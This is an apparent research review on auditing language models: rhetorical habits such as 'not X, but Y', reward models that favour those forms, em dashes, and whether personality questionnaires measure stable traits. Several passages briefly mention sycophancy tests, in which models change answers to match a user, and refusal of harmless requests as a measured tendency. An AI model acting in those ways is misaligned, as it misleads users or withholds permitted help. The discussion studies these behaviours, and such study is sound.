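Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, 200 of which contain a misconception, and each model writes "not X, but Y" in 100 of its answers. The first model uses the phrase in 80 of the 200 answers where there is a misconception to correct (40%) and in 20 of the other 800 (2.5%). The second uses it in 20 of the 200 (10%) and 80 of the 800 (also 10%). Only the first model's use depends on whether there is something to correct, so an auditor has to look at when a phrase occurs, as well as how often, to find out whether a habit is sensitive to context.

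Sorting texts by genre is a first step in finding where a stylistic habit comes from. Boggia compared how often three Claude models and human writers used "not X, but Y" and similar constructions. In speeches, the models used them about twice as often as people did (33.5 against 14.9 per 10,000 words), but in informal answers to questions, far less often (1.3 against 8.2). Averaging over genres would partly hide both differences. The comparison is only suggestive, because neither difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for the seven genres tested, and the human speakers included Jefferson and Lincoln.

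### "Not X, but Y" in Mandarin

In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) examined individual uses of *bushi X, ershi Y*, the Mandarin form of "not X, but Y". They collected 5,285 answers from five commercial models to 1,061 Chinese prompts. In the same amount of text, the models used the form from 2.5 times (GLM) to 9.2 times (DeepSeek) as often as human writers did. These ratios are rough because the human texts answered different prompts and contained only 38 occurrences.

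Peng and colleagues used a decision tree to judge whether a use was appropriate. They first checked for defects, such as rejecting something true or attributing to someone a view they don't hold. They then checked whether anything in the context gave a reason to consider X, and whether rejecting X added anything. For example, "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but the disk" is useful to someone who has just upgraded the CPU to no effect. If nobody has mentioned the CPU, the context gives no reason for the correction, and if the answer has already ruled the CPU out, the correction is redundant. They called uses that passed every test "substantive" and those that were correct but unneeded "optional".

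| Type of use | Models (307 uses) | Humans (33 uses) |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 45.9% | 63.6% |
| Optional, all kinds | 52.8% | 33.3% |
| – nothing in the context raised X | 24.1% | 12.1% |
| – rejecting X added nothing new | 28.0% | 21.2% |
| Defective | 1.3% | 3.0% |

The models seldom made a false correction, but about half of their corrections were unnecessary. The comparison with people is much less certain. With only 33 human uses, the 95% interval for the unnecessary share runs from about 20% to 50%, so the true gap between models and people could be large or almost zero. The labelling also differed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the models' uses and people reviewed the labels, while Codex labelled the human uses without human review. Two people with a background in linguistics labelled the same 100 cases and agreed on the main category in 77. The paper calls this moderate agreement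 but reports a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of only 0.077. If both people used the labels in roughly the proportions shown for the models, 77% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.55, so the printed figure is probably a mistake.

The models seem to have some sensitivity to whether a correction is needed, since 45.9% of their uses are substantive and occasions that need a correction surely make up much less than half of ordinary text. The tree cannot fully settle this, because it starts from the uses and misses the occasions when a correction was needed and the model didn't make one. If the labelled uses are typical, the models make perhaps 2 to 7 times as many necessary corrections per character as people do, and 4 to 15 times as many unnecessary ones. Banning the phrase would remove the necessary corrections along with the unnecessary ones.

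Peng and colleagues found that the median substantive correction came about a third of the way through an answer, while the median redundant one came 86% of the way through. About a third of the redundant corrections followed a cue that the answer was summing up. The models may therefore be responding to context after all, with the approaching end of an answer as one trigger for the phrase.

### "Rather than" in research papers

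English has several ways to make the same contrast, including "rather than" and "instead of". Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found that the frequency of "rather than" in papers on language technology rose from 0.13 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026, while "instead of" became less common. They also asked models to write papers from the titles and abstracts of 400 real ones. GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol used "rather than" in every paper, between 1.6 and 2.2 times per 1,000 words in their first drafts. The older GPT-4o used it far less.

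They judged a use inappropriate if it annoyed a reader. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses without knowing the source. One found 1.6% of the 2019 uses and 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying, and the other found 0% and 8.3%. As in the Mandarin result, most uses were acceptable even where the phrase was very common. But the two readers seldom objected to the same uses. Of the 91 that annoyed one and the 66 that annoyed the other, only 19 annoyed both. Both readers had expected the recent papers to annoy them more, but they could not apply this expectation to individual sentences because they didn't know the source.

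Zamaraeva and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 revise papers the models had written, in response to a critical review. The rate of "rather than" changed little, but the share of uses that annoyed one reader rose from 10.2% to 22.7%, a change that a word count would have missed. The increase came largely from disavowals such as "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism", in which the writer declines to make a stronger claim. Only one reader has labelled these papers so far.

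### Evaluators that reward the form

Post-training often relies on a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers containing a useful phrase, whether or not the context calls for it, the other model could learn to overuse that phrase.

Peng and colleagues tested this by editing the answers. One edit reversed the order to "Y, not X", and another kept only Y. Three of five open reward models preferred the original order in 68% to 77% of comparisons without a tie, even when the correction was optional. The preference persisted among pairs with identical scores for general quality. A fourth model had a weaker preference for the original, and the fifth preferred the reversed order.

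They also used two language models as judges. A score of 0.5 meant a tie, and higher scores favoured the original. When the judges compared the original with the version that kept only Y, Claude Sonnet 5.5's average score was 0.632 if the correction was substantive and 0.630 if nothing in the context had raised X. GPT-6.1-sol preferred the original much less strongly, and its scores also showed no detectable difference between the two cases. One answer claimed that Messi's World Cup title came "not because he finally won" but because he had spent two decades earning his redemption, although nobody had suggested otherwise. The judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it. These judges seem less sensitive to context than the models that wrote the answers.

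Zamaraeva and colleagues used four reward models, all from the Skywork series, to score 424 English sentences with and without their "rather than" clause. The models gave the sentence with the clause a higher score in 76% to 89% of cases. Much of this difference came from length, because a neutral clause of the same length also raised the score. The original still scored higher than the neutral version in 67% to 71% of cases, but each sentence had only one neutral replacement, so the content of the clause may explain some of the remaining difference. Human raters also seem to prefer answers with "rather than". In two datasets of human preferences, such answers had 37% and 24% higher odds of being chosen, after adjusting for length.

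Instructing a model to be honest can change how often it uses antithesis. Each system prompt in UltraFeedback, a dataset of model answers, included a randomly chosen principle, such as helpfulness or honesty, so Zamaraeva and colleagues could treat differences in wording as effects of the instruction. Compared with the helpfulness principle, the honesty principle raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34%, and lowered the odds of "not only X but Y" by 32%. The answers came from 2023 models, and an instruction in a prompt may not have the same effect as training a model to be honest.

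### Changes across training stages

If preferences cause the habit, it should grow during post-training. Peng and colleagues tested this on 12 saved versions of open models from five families. The density of the Mandarin form rose in all five families after training on example answers, and rose again in the two families with a preference-trained version. In one family, however, excluding answers that had been cut off turned the first rise into a fall. Ten of the 12 versions also used the form less than half as often as the open version that used it most, and well below the human rate, so they are poor examples of the habit.

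The training data are also inconclusive. In two public collections, the preferred answers contained the form 14.7% and 26.5% more often than the rejected ones, but the first figure is based on 86 preferred and 75 rejected answers containing the form, out of about 272,000 pairs. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero after adjusting for length and the share of Chinese text. Peng and colleagues describe this evidence as observational and call for controlled retraining.

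Zamaraeva and colleagues tested one of the same models, Tülu 3 8B, on English research papers and found that it used "rather than" no more often at the end of post-training than after training on example answers. The two studies differ in language, phrases and task, and both have small counts, so their results may not conflict. Together they suggest that post-training does not always produce the habit. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that it comes from the particular preference data and objectives used to train commercial models.

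### Em dashes and markdown

Many readers take the em dash, the long dash, as a sign of machine writing. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, proposes that models learn to mark boundaries with dashes from text full of markdown, a notation for formatting plain text in which a hash sign marks a heading and a hyphen can start a bullet point. When models have to write plain prose, they drop the headings and bullets but keep the em dash because it is also ordinary punctuation. On this account, post-training then strengthens or weakens the tendency.

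Freeburg asked 12 models for essays of about 1,000 words, with and without an instruction to avoid markdown. The instruction removed nearly all the headings, bullets and bold text. Its effect on em dashes varied much more. A further experiment with four of the models added an explicit ban on em dashes, with these rates per 1,000 words:

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
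|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No markdown or em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published essays by humans averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1's rate is within the human range. Two Llama models produced no em dashes.

These measurements are useful whatever causes the em dashes, but they don't establish that markdown is responsible. Freeburg did not analyse any training data. The one comparison of a model before and after post-training found four em dashes in 8,186 words from the original Llama 3.1 8B and none from the post-trained version, so a weak tendency disappeared. Freeburg acknowledges that the theory is hard to refute, since high rates can be attributed to amplification and low rates to suppression. Some results also fit the theory badly.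 A ban on markdown removed almost all em dashes from Claude Opus 4.6's output, which should not have happened if em dashes survive because models don't treat them as formatting. Rival explanations include the popularity of the em dash in nineteenth-century books and raters' belief that it sounds educated. A model trained on very little markdown would provide a better test.

The suppression results show how the habit depends on instructions. GPT-4.1's habit is unusually resistant, since it kept about a third of its em dashes despite an explicit ban. Claude Opus 4.6 used none under the ban, but it still tends to use them when the instruction is absent. Suppressing one form can also coincide with a rise in another. When GPT-6-sol revised its papers based on 2026 abstracts, "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94. Zamaraeva and colleagues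 found that one form seldom replaced the other within the same sentence, but an auditor who counted only "rather than" would have seen an improvement and missed the rise in "X, not Y".

Boggia argues that the target for "not X, but Y" and similar forms should be the human rate for each genre. In Italian speeches, a one-line instruction cut these forms from 39.6 to 10.9 per 10,000 words, close to the human rate of about 14. Fine-tuning a smaller model on plain answers cut its rate across three genres from 75.4 to 1.7, far below the human rates for speeches and arguments. Even a model that matched the human rate could still use these forms to correct things nobody had said.

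## Do personality questionnaires measure stable traits in models?

Calling a model "agreeable" or "anxious" is a larger claim than saying that it overuses "rather than". Psychologists measure such traits in people with questionnaires, and many researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models. A typical item is a statement such as "I worry about things", which the respondent rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The best-known questionnaires cover five broad traits, called the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). A respondent's score for a trait is the average rating across its items.

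Suppose a model scores 4.2 out of 5 for agreeableness. To infer a disposition from this score, an auditor needs to know whether the model's ratings depend on what the statements mean, and whether they would be similar if the statements were reworded or reordered.

### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if its measurements are consistent, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale can be very reliable, but it is not a valid measure of height. For questionnaires, a common measure of reliability is Cronbach's alpha. If a trait has k items and the average correlation between pairs of items is r̄, then

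α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Cronbach's alpha rises whenever answers to different items correlate, whatever the reason, so it can be high even when the items don't measure one thing. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.81, which psychologists usually take as a sign that the items measure a single trait.

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) make the most thorough case for testing models this way. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, and 11 tests of related characteristics such as aggression and creativity. Calculating correlations requires many respondents, so they simulated 1,250 with each model by combining 50 short self-descriptions, such as "My favorite holiday is Halloween", with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer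 options. They put each item in a separate prompt and recorded the option to which the model gave the highest probability.

The researchers checked validity in three ways. Scores for a trait should correlate with scores for the same trait on the other questionnaire (convergent validity) and much less with scores for different traits (discriminant validity). Scores should also relate to other measures as they do in people (criterion validity). For example, more agreeable respondents should report less aggression.

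In large models with post-training, the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.90 for both GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B. The correlation was about zero for three Llama 2 models without post-training, and between about 0.6 and 0.8 for their chat versions. Discriminant validity was harder to achieve. Only five of the 18 models met the researchers' criterion that same-trait correlations exceed correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. The version published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, accordingly limits the claim to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations".

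Serapio-García and colleagues also tried to set the traits by prompt. They used 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to define nine levels of each trait. Between the lowest and highest levels, the median score of Flan-PaLM 540B moved by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4, compared with only 0.78 for the smaller Mistral 7B Instruct. Four of the models then wrote social media posts under the same prompts, and a separate program rated the personality they expressed. The questionnaire scores correlated with these ratings at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

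That comparison is biased in the models' favour, because the same prompt shaped both measurements. A model told to be extremely talkative will agree that it is talkative and will also write chatty posts. If an actor filled in a questionnaire 1,250 times, each time in a different role, we would learn a lot about the actor's skill from consistent answers but very little about the actor's own character. The experiments do support the claim that large post-trained models tend to express a described personality consistently across quite different tasks, which is useful to anyone who writes persona prompts. They don't establish whether a model has a personality of its own when the prompt doesn't describe one.

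### Changing the order and wording of the questions

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, tested how much the answers change when the questionnaire changes in ways that shouldn't matter. They used the 44-item Big Five questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad, whose 27 items measure Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Most comparisons covered 23 open models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. In the main test, each model answered the questions one at a time in a continuing conversation, at temperature zero, and this was repeated for 250 random question orders.

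Models answered the same question differently when the questions came in a different order. Answers varied less in larger models, but even in models with over 400 billion parameters, their standard deviations were above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Random sampling cannot explain this, because the temperature was zero. Each prompt included the earlier questions and answers, so changing the order changed the text the model was continuing.

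A model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3 on that question. That is noticeable for a single question, but it matters less for a trait score, which averages about nine questions. If the changes in the nine answers were independent, the standard deviation of the score would be about 0.1. If one early answer shifted all the later ones in the same direction, the score would vary about as much as the single answers do. An auditor therefore needs to know how much the trait score varies, as well as how much the individual answers do.

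Tosato and colleagues tested the effect of wording with 100 paraphrases of each question. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing produced more variation than reordering did. In the 19 smaller models, the difference was not significant. Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation, rather than starting a new conversation for each question, made the small models much less consistent and the large ones more consistent. The reported p-value for this result in the large models is below 0.001, but the test they used cannot give a value below 0.125 from four pairs of observations. They must have counted individual questions as observations, so the result is weak evidence about whether other large models would behave the same way.

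Tosato and colleagues found that models usually gave more variable answers when they reasoned first. This was true both when they compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude, and when they raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. In GPT-OSS and Qwen3, perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the tokens it produces, mostly fell as the answers became more variable. The researchers suggest that the model writes a different justification in each run, which then leads it to a particular rating. If so, a model can assign nearly all its probability to one answer in each run and still give different answers across runs. An auditor cannot rely on confidence within one run instead of repeating the question.

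It is unclear what a questionnaire item such as "Is depressed, blue" means for a program, so Tosato and colleagues rewrote such items to describe a model's output. That item became "Focuses on negative aspects". The rewritten questionnaires produced about as much variation as the originals, so human-centred wording is unlikely to be the main cause of the variation, although nobody had validated the new items as measures of the same traits.

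Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. This goes well beyond their evidence, because they didn't isolate the effect of architecture or give people the same reordered and paraphrased questions for comparison. They do show that a single run of a questionnaire is a poor basis for a personality profile, and that any disposition inferred from a questionnaire has to be described as conditional on the preceding conversation.

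### Separating a trait from a response bias

Averaging over many orders and wordings would reduce this variation, but it would not remove an error that pushes every answer the same way, such as response bias, the tendency to choose one end of a scale or one labelled option regardless of the question. Questionnaire designers guard against this bias with reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates a low level of the trait. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse-keyed one. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

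Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turned this observation into a measurement. They model the answer of respondent i to item j as

x_ij = m + k_j (θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the respondent's trait level, b_i is the response bias and ε_ij is random noise. The key k_j is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. A higher trait level therefore raises scores on forward items and lowers them on reverse items, while the bias shifts both in the same direction.

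On a scale from 1 to 5 the midpoint is 3. Averaging over many items makes the noise negligible, which leaves a forward mean F and a reverse mean R:

F = θ + b

R = 6 − θ + b

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = 3 + ½(F − R)

b = ½(F + R) − 3

Suppose a model's mean rating is 4.2 on the forward items for extraversion and 3.6 on the reverse items. The trait estimate is 3 + ½(4.2 − 3.6) = 3.3, slightly above the midpoint. The bias estimate is ½(4.2 + 3.6) − 3 = 0.9, so the model tends to rate statements almost a full point too high regardless of their content. A questionnaire with only forward items would give the model a score of 4.2 and make it look very extraverted, while one with only reverse items, recoded as usual by subtracting each rating from 6, would give 2.4 and make it look introverted. These scores differ by 1.8,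 twice the bias.

The same equations show what drives the differences within a group of respondents. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means will have low reverse means, and the correlation between the two will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both means will rise and fall together. In symbols, Cov(F, R) = σ_b² − σ_θ², where the two terms are the variances of the bias and the trait. If bias and trait are independent and the noise is negligible, F and R each have variance σ_b² + σ_θ². Their correlation ρ then gives the share of the variation that comes from bias:

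bias share = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_θ²) = (1 + ρ) / 2

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item questionnaire to 56 post-trained models, treating each model as one respondent, and compared the results with existing answers from 20,993 people.

| Trait | Forward–reverse correlation, 56 models | Forward–reverse correlation, 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
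| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

These correlations imply that response bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Excluding the five models that answered every item with the same number still leaves correlations of +0.55 to +0.74, or bias shares of roughly 78% to 87%. Leaving out the reverse items that contain a negation hardly changed the correlations, so trouble with negation does not explain the result either.

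### How bias can look like reliability

If one model answers 4 to all ten forward-keyed items on a questionnaire and another answers 2 to all of them, the first scores higher on every item. The items therefore correlate perfectly and alpha is 1, even though neither model's answers depend on the content. If five of the items are instead reverse-keyed and then recoded, the first model scores 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reversed ones, while the second scores 2 and 4. Items with the same keying still correlate at +1, but items with opposite keying correlate at −1, so the average correlation over all pairs is −0.11 and the questionnaire no longer appears reliable.

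Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 29 scales and tasks covering the Big Five and attitudes to risk. The correlation between a scale's share of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation between its items was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96, which would normally count as good to excellent, but consistency fell to about zero on balanced scales. The relationship held in ten prompting conditions, which varied the conversation history, how answers were read and the order of the options.

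Behavioural tasks were no less vulnerable to response bias. If a researcher always labels the riskier of two lotteries "B", a model that tends to pick the label "B" will look risk-seeking. Only a task that sometimes labels the riskier lottery "A" can reveal the mistake.

The ten proprietary models in the study, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, were less biased than the open ones. Their average bias was 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open models, across the scales and tasks with both kinds of item. The human average was 0.09, but this understates how biased individual people are, because biases in opposite directions cancel in an average. The proprietary models were about as biased as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Among the open models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters,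 larger models were only slightly less biased, and the relationship between size and bias was not statistically significant for any trait.

### Differences between models and tendencies within one

The figure of 81% to 90% is the share of the differences between models that comes from bias, not the share of a model's answers. If 56 models all had an agreeableness of 4.2 and differed only in response bias, their forward and reverse means would correlate at +1, and the bias share would be 100%. Every model would still have a marked tendency to give agreeable answers.

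The real models' trait estimates, by contrast, lay mostly near the midpoint, but most of these models were small. The larger models that Tosato and colleagues tested scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism and the three dark traits. A general tendency to choose high numbers would have raised answers to forward-scored items on both questionnaires, so it cannot easily explain why some scores rose with size and others fell. The larger models seem to respond to the content of the items. The pattern fits a tendency to give socially approved answers, which is a disposition, but a different one from being calm or kind.

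The two most important studies also conflict less than their titles suggest. Serapio-García and colleagues used the same 300-item questionnaire as Meyer and colleagues, and 40% to 60% of its items for each trait are reverse-keyed. A bias towards high or low answers lowers reliability on such a questionnaire, so it cannot explain the high reliability that Serapio-García and colleagues reported. The studies differ in that Serapio-García and colleagues compared one model's answers under many self-descriptions, while Meyer and colleagues compared many models with no persona. A model's answers can differ clearly between personas even if its default profile is hard to tell apart from those of other models.

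Response bias is itself a stable tendency. Meyer and colleagues found that each model's bias was fairly consistent in direction and size within a questionnaire, and within a type of test such as rating scales, but less so between rating scales and choice tasks. They describe the apparent profiles as artefacts of the instrument rather than properties of the models. That is right about the traits, but a tendency to choose high numbers on five-point scales is still a disposition, and it matters whenever a model is used to rate things. Some models lean high and others low, so a general tendency to please the user does not fully explain the bias, and Meyer and colleagues leave its cause open.

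Their equations also leave out some known habits, such as a preference for extreme answers or for the midpoint, and can give wrong estimates near the ends of the scale. A model with a trait level of 4.5 and a bias of 0.9 should average 5.4 on forward items, but the scale stops at 5. If the model's mean is 5 instead, the method will estimate a trait of 4.3 and a bias of 0.7. An error of this size would not overturn the main result, but it could affect a close comparison between two models. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no dispositions, and they point to newer methods that may be better at finding them, including one based on ratings of over 100,000 words.

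### Whether "personality" applies at all

Even a questionnaire free of response bias might measure something other than personality. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) list six features that psychologists commonly expect of a personality trait. It should be internal, stable over time and consistent across situations, and it should distinguish individuals, influence behaviour and summarise that behaviour well. They review the research on models and conclude that models don't fully meet any of the six criteria.

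There is plenty of evidence against consistency across situations, since many studies have found that prompts and conversation partners change the scores. There is little evidence on stability over time. Some studies got similar scores on repeated tests but did not report the usual measure of agreement, and another found limited stability. Studies also disagree about whether the scores predict a model's other behaviour. It would be fairer to say that stability over time and prediction of behaviour have not been shown than to say that these criteria are not met.

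Whether a trait distinguishes individuals matters less to an auditor than to a psychologist, because an audit should report a harmful disposition even if every commercial model shares it.

*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) tested 244 models from 49 families. It first assessed content validity, meaning whether the questionnaire items are suitable for describing what is being tested. The original human items did not reach an adequate standard, but items adapted to language models could. Even so, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the Big Five traits also correlated with one another at 0.92 or higher, so a score for one added almost nothing to a score for another.

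A shared tendency to give socially approved answers could explain that collapse. In direct comparisons, models scored higher on socially desirable traits after post-training than before. So the questionnaires detect an effect of post-training, but "conscientious" and "agreeable" are misleading names for it if the models barely distinguish between the two traits.

### Scores as readings under stated conditions

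A questionnaire score can be useful even to someone who doesn't believe models have personalities. Zierahn and colleagues allow that the tests may capture changeable patterns that matter to a model's users. On this view, a score shows how a particular model answers certain questions in a certain setting, and an auditor learns most by changing the setting.

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) addressed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients and then gave them the GAD-7, a seven-question test for anxiety. Scores fell in the range that counts as moderate or severe anxiety in people in 80% of sessions when the therapist's manner was warm, in 96% when the therapist used a cognitive therapy style, and in none when the therapist was neutral or kept clear boundaries. Claude repeatedly declined to play the client.

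The scores also depended on how the questions were presented. ChatGPT in its extended thinking mode scored 12 out of 21 when the questions came one at a time and 0 when they all came at once. It often recognised the questionnaire when it saw all the questions together. Khadangi and colleagues do not treat any of these scores as a diagnosis. Scores that depend so much on the setting are close to useless as evidence of anxiety, but they support a specific prediction that a warm therapeutic conversation will lead these models to describe themselves as anxious. This matters to a company that offers a chatbot to distressed people, and an auditor can test it with new wordings and therapist styles.

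The same approach works for comparing two versions of a model. The auditor gives both versions the same balanced questionnaire in many orders and wordings, and reports the forward mean (F) and reverse mean (R) separately. If F rises from 3.5 to 4.1 while R falls from 2.5 to 1.9, the trait estimate also rises from 3.5 to 4.1 and the bias stays at zero. If both means rise by 0.6, only the bias has changed. A questionnaire with only forward items would show the same increase in both cases.

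When a questionnaire has no reverse items, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the response scale for half of its items, so that 1 means "strongly agree". Reversing it for every item does not help, because a preference for high numbers would then lower all the scores. Reversing half would take much less work than writing new items, but they have not tested it.

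## Do models' descriptions of themselves match what they do?

An auditor can also compare models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour. If models that call themselves cautious turn down more borderline requests, their answers are useful regardless of what produced them. Most studies that make this comparison have found little or no relationship. However, models fine-tuned to behave in a particular way can often describe that behaviour, even though nothing in their training data described it.

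### A questionnaire written for models

A Big Five score may fail to predict what a model does because human traits such as "extraversion" may not describe anything that varies between models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tried to rule out this explanation by writing 300 items about things models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. The items were 240 statements to rate from 1 to 5 and 60 scenarios with four possible responses each. Contreras gave every item to 25 models from 17 developers 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

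Factor analysis, which groups items whose ratings rise and fall together, produced five scales from 100 of the statements: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Each half of the runs produced nearly the same scales, and Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for all five.

To measure behaviour, Contreras sent each model 20 everyday user messages, five times each, and collected 2,500 answers. Three LLM judges (language models that score other models' outputs) rated the answers on all five characteristics, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The people's ratings correlated with the judges' at 0.51 when averaged by model, so the models differed in ways that outside observers could see. The models' own descriptions correlated with the people's ratings at only 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

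Noisy ratings lower any correlation, so these figures need a ceiling for comparison. If r_xx is the reliability of the self-report score and r_yy is the reliability of the human ratings, then the highest correlation to expect, even if both measure exactly the same thing, is

ceiling = √(r_xx · r_yy)

For guardedness, the reliabilities were 0.975 and 0.62, which gives a ceiling of 0.78.

| Scale | Self-report and people | Ceiling | Self-report and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
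|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.78 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Guardedness has the highest ceiling, so unreliable ratings can't explain why the models' descriptions failed to match. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The test is limited because only four of the 20 messages targeted guardedness. Others were questions such as when the Roman Empire fell or how many litter boxes two cats need, which would hardly reveal a tendency to refuse borderline requests. The correlation on the four relevant messages was 0.35, which could easily be chance. The result is therefore better evidence about everyday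 conversation than about risky requests.

Verbosity is the exception, since its correlation of 0.40 is 71% of the ceiling. But with 25 models, the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. One model, GPT-5.4 Nano, contributes about 0.26 of the 0.40 because it was far below average on both measures. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12), though it predicted how often the model offered further help somewhat better (0.35).

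### Why consistent answers did not predict behaviour

Meyer and colleagues found that models' high alphas disappear on scales balanced with reverse-keyed items. Contreras's questionnaire is consistent with this, because its final scales are not balanced. About half of the 240 statements were reverse-keyed for the characteristic they were meant to measure, but the factor analysis regrouped them. In the published scoring key, agreeing with any of the 29 responsiveness or 26 deference statements lowers the score on that scale, while agreeing with any statement in the other three scales raises it. A model inclined to agree with everything would look unresponsive, undeferential, guarded, bold and verbose.

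Some statements on the same scale contradict each other. The responsiveness scale includes "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification" and a statement about following instructions exactly as given. Agreeing with either one lowers the score. On the boldness scale, models score higher for saying that they speak plainly without qualification, and also for saying that they add unnecessary reminders that individual situations differ. Response bias explains these pairings more easily than a trait does. Contreras acknowledges that bias may have inflated the alphas and advises caution, especially about boldness and verbosity, but the scoring key suggests that the same caution should apply to all five scales.

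The same 25 models also took a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. For extraversion, alpha was 0.93 on the forward-keyed items alone and 0.17 on the full scale, a sharp drop like the one Meyer and colleagues reported. The other four traits had alphas between 0.63 and 0.80 on their full scales, so bias does not dominate all of the models' self-descriptions. The difference in keying therefore explains the apparent conflict between the two studies. We can't tell how much of the consistency in the five new scales comes from bias, because they have no reverse-keyed items.

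Even without the bias, a model's descriptions of itself could be coherent but wrong. There is some reason to suspect this, because models' scores on the scenarios were unrelated to their scores on statements about the same characteristics (average correlation −0.07).

### Agreement with LLM judges

On responsiveness, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the people's ratings. An auditor who checked the scale only against LLM judges would have concluded that it worked fairly well. The difference between the two correlations may be due to chance, because its p-value of 0.04 would not be significant after correcting for the five scales tested.

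If the difference is real, length and formatting don't explain it, because adjusting for answer length, markdown and exclamation marks raised the correlation with the judges to 0.67. Two possible explanations haven't been tested. Contreras suggests that models and judges may have learned the same standard of what a helpful assistant sounds like. Given the scoring key, more capable models may also be less likely to agree with statements indiscriminately and more likely to write answers that judges prefer.

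The LLM judges' bias is easier to see in their verbosity ratings, which correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Before using an LLM judge to validate self-reports, an auditor should compare a sample of its scores with human ratings of the same answers.

### Predicting choices and rates

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' self-reports with their behaviour in set tasks. The researchers gave 12 post-trained models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, then tested their risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. To test sycophancy, they asked a model to answer a moral dilemma, then presented it again with a user's conflicting opinion and recorded whether the model changed its answer.

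About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance, so the questionnaire scores may carry some information about behaviour. But only 52% of the significant associations ran in the direction psychologists would expect in people, and guessing would give 50%, so the trait names are a poor guide to what the scores indicate. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82% of its associations in the expected direction.

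Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable. The models' agreeableness scores rose sharply, but the instruction had little or no consistent effect on whether they gave in to the user. Serapio-García and colleagues had found that persona prompts changed questionnaire answers and social media posts together. The two results are compatible if a persona changes how a model writes more than what it chooses.

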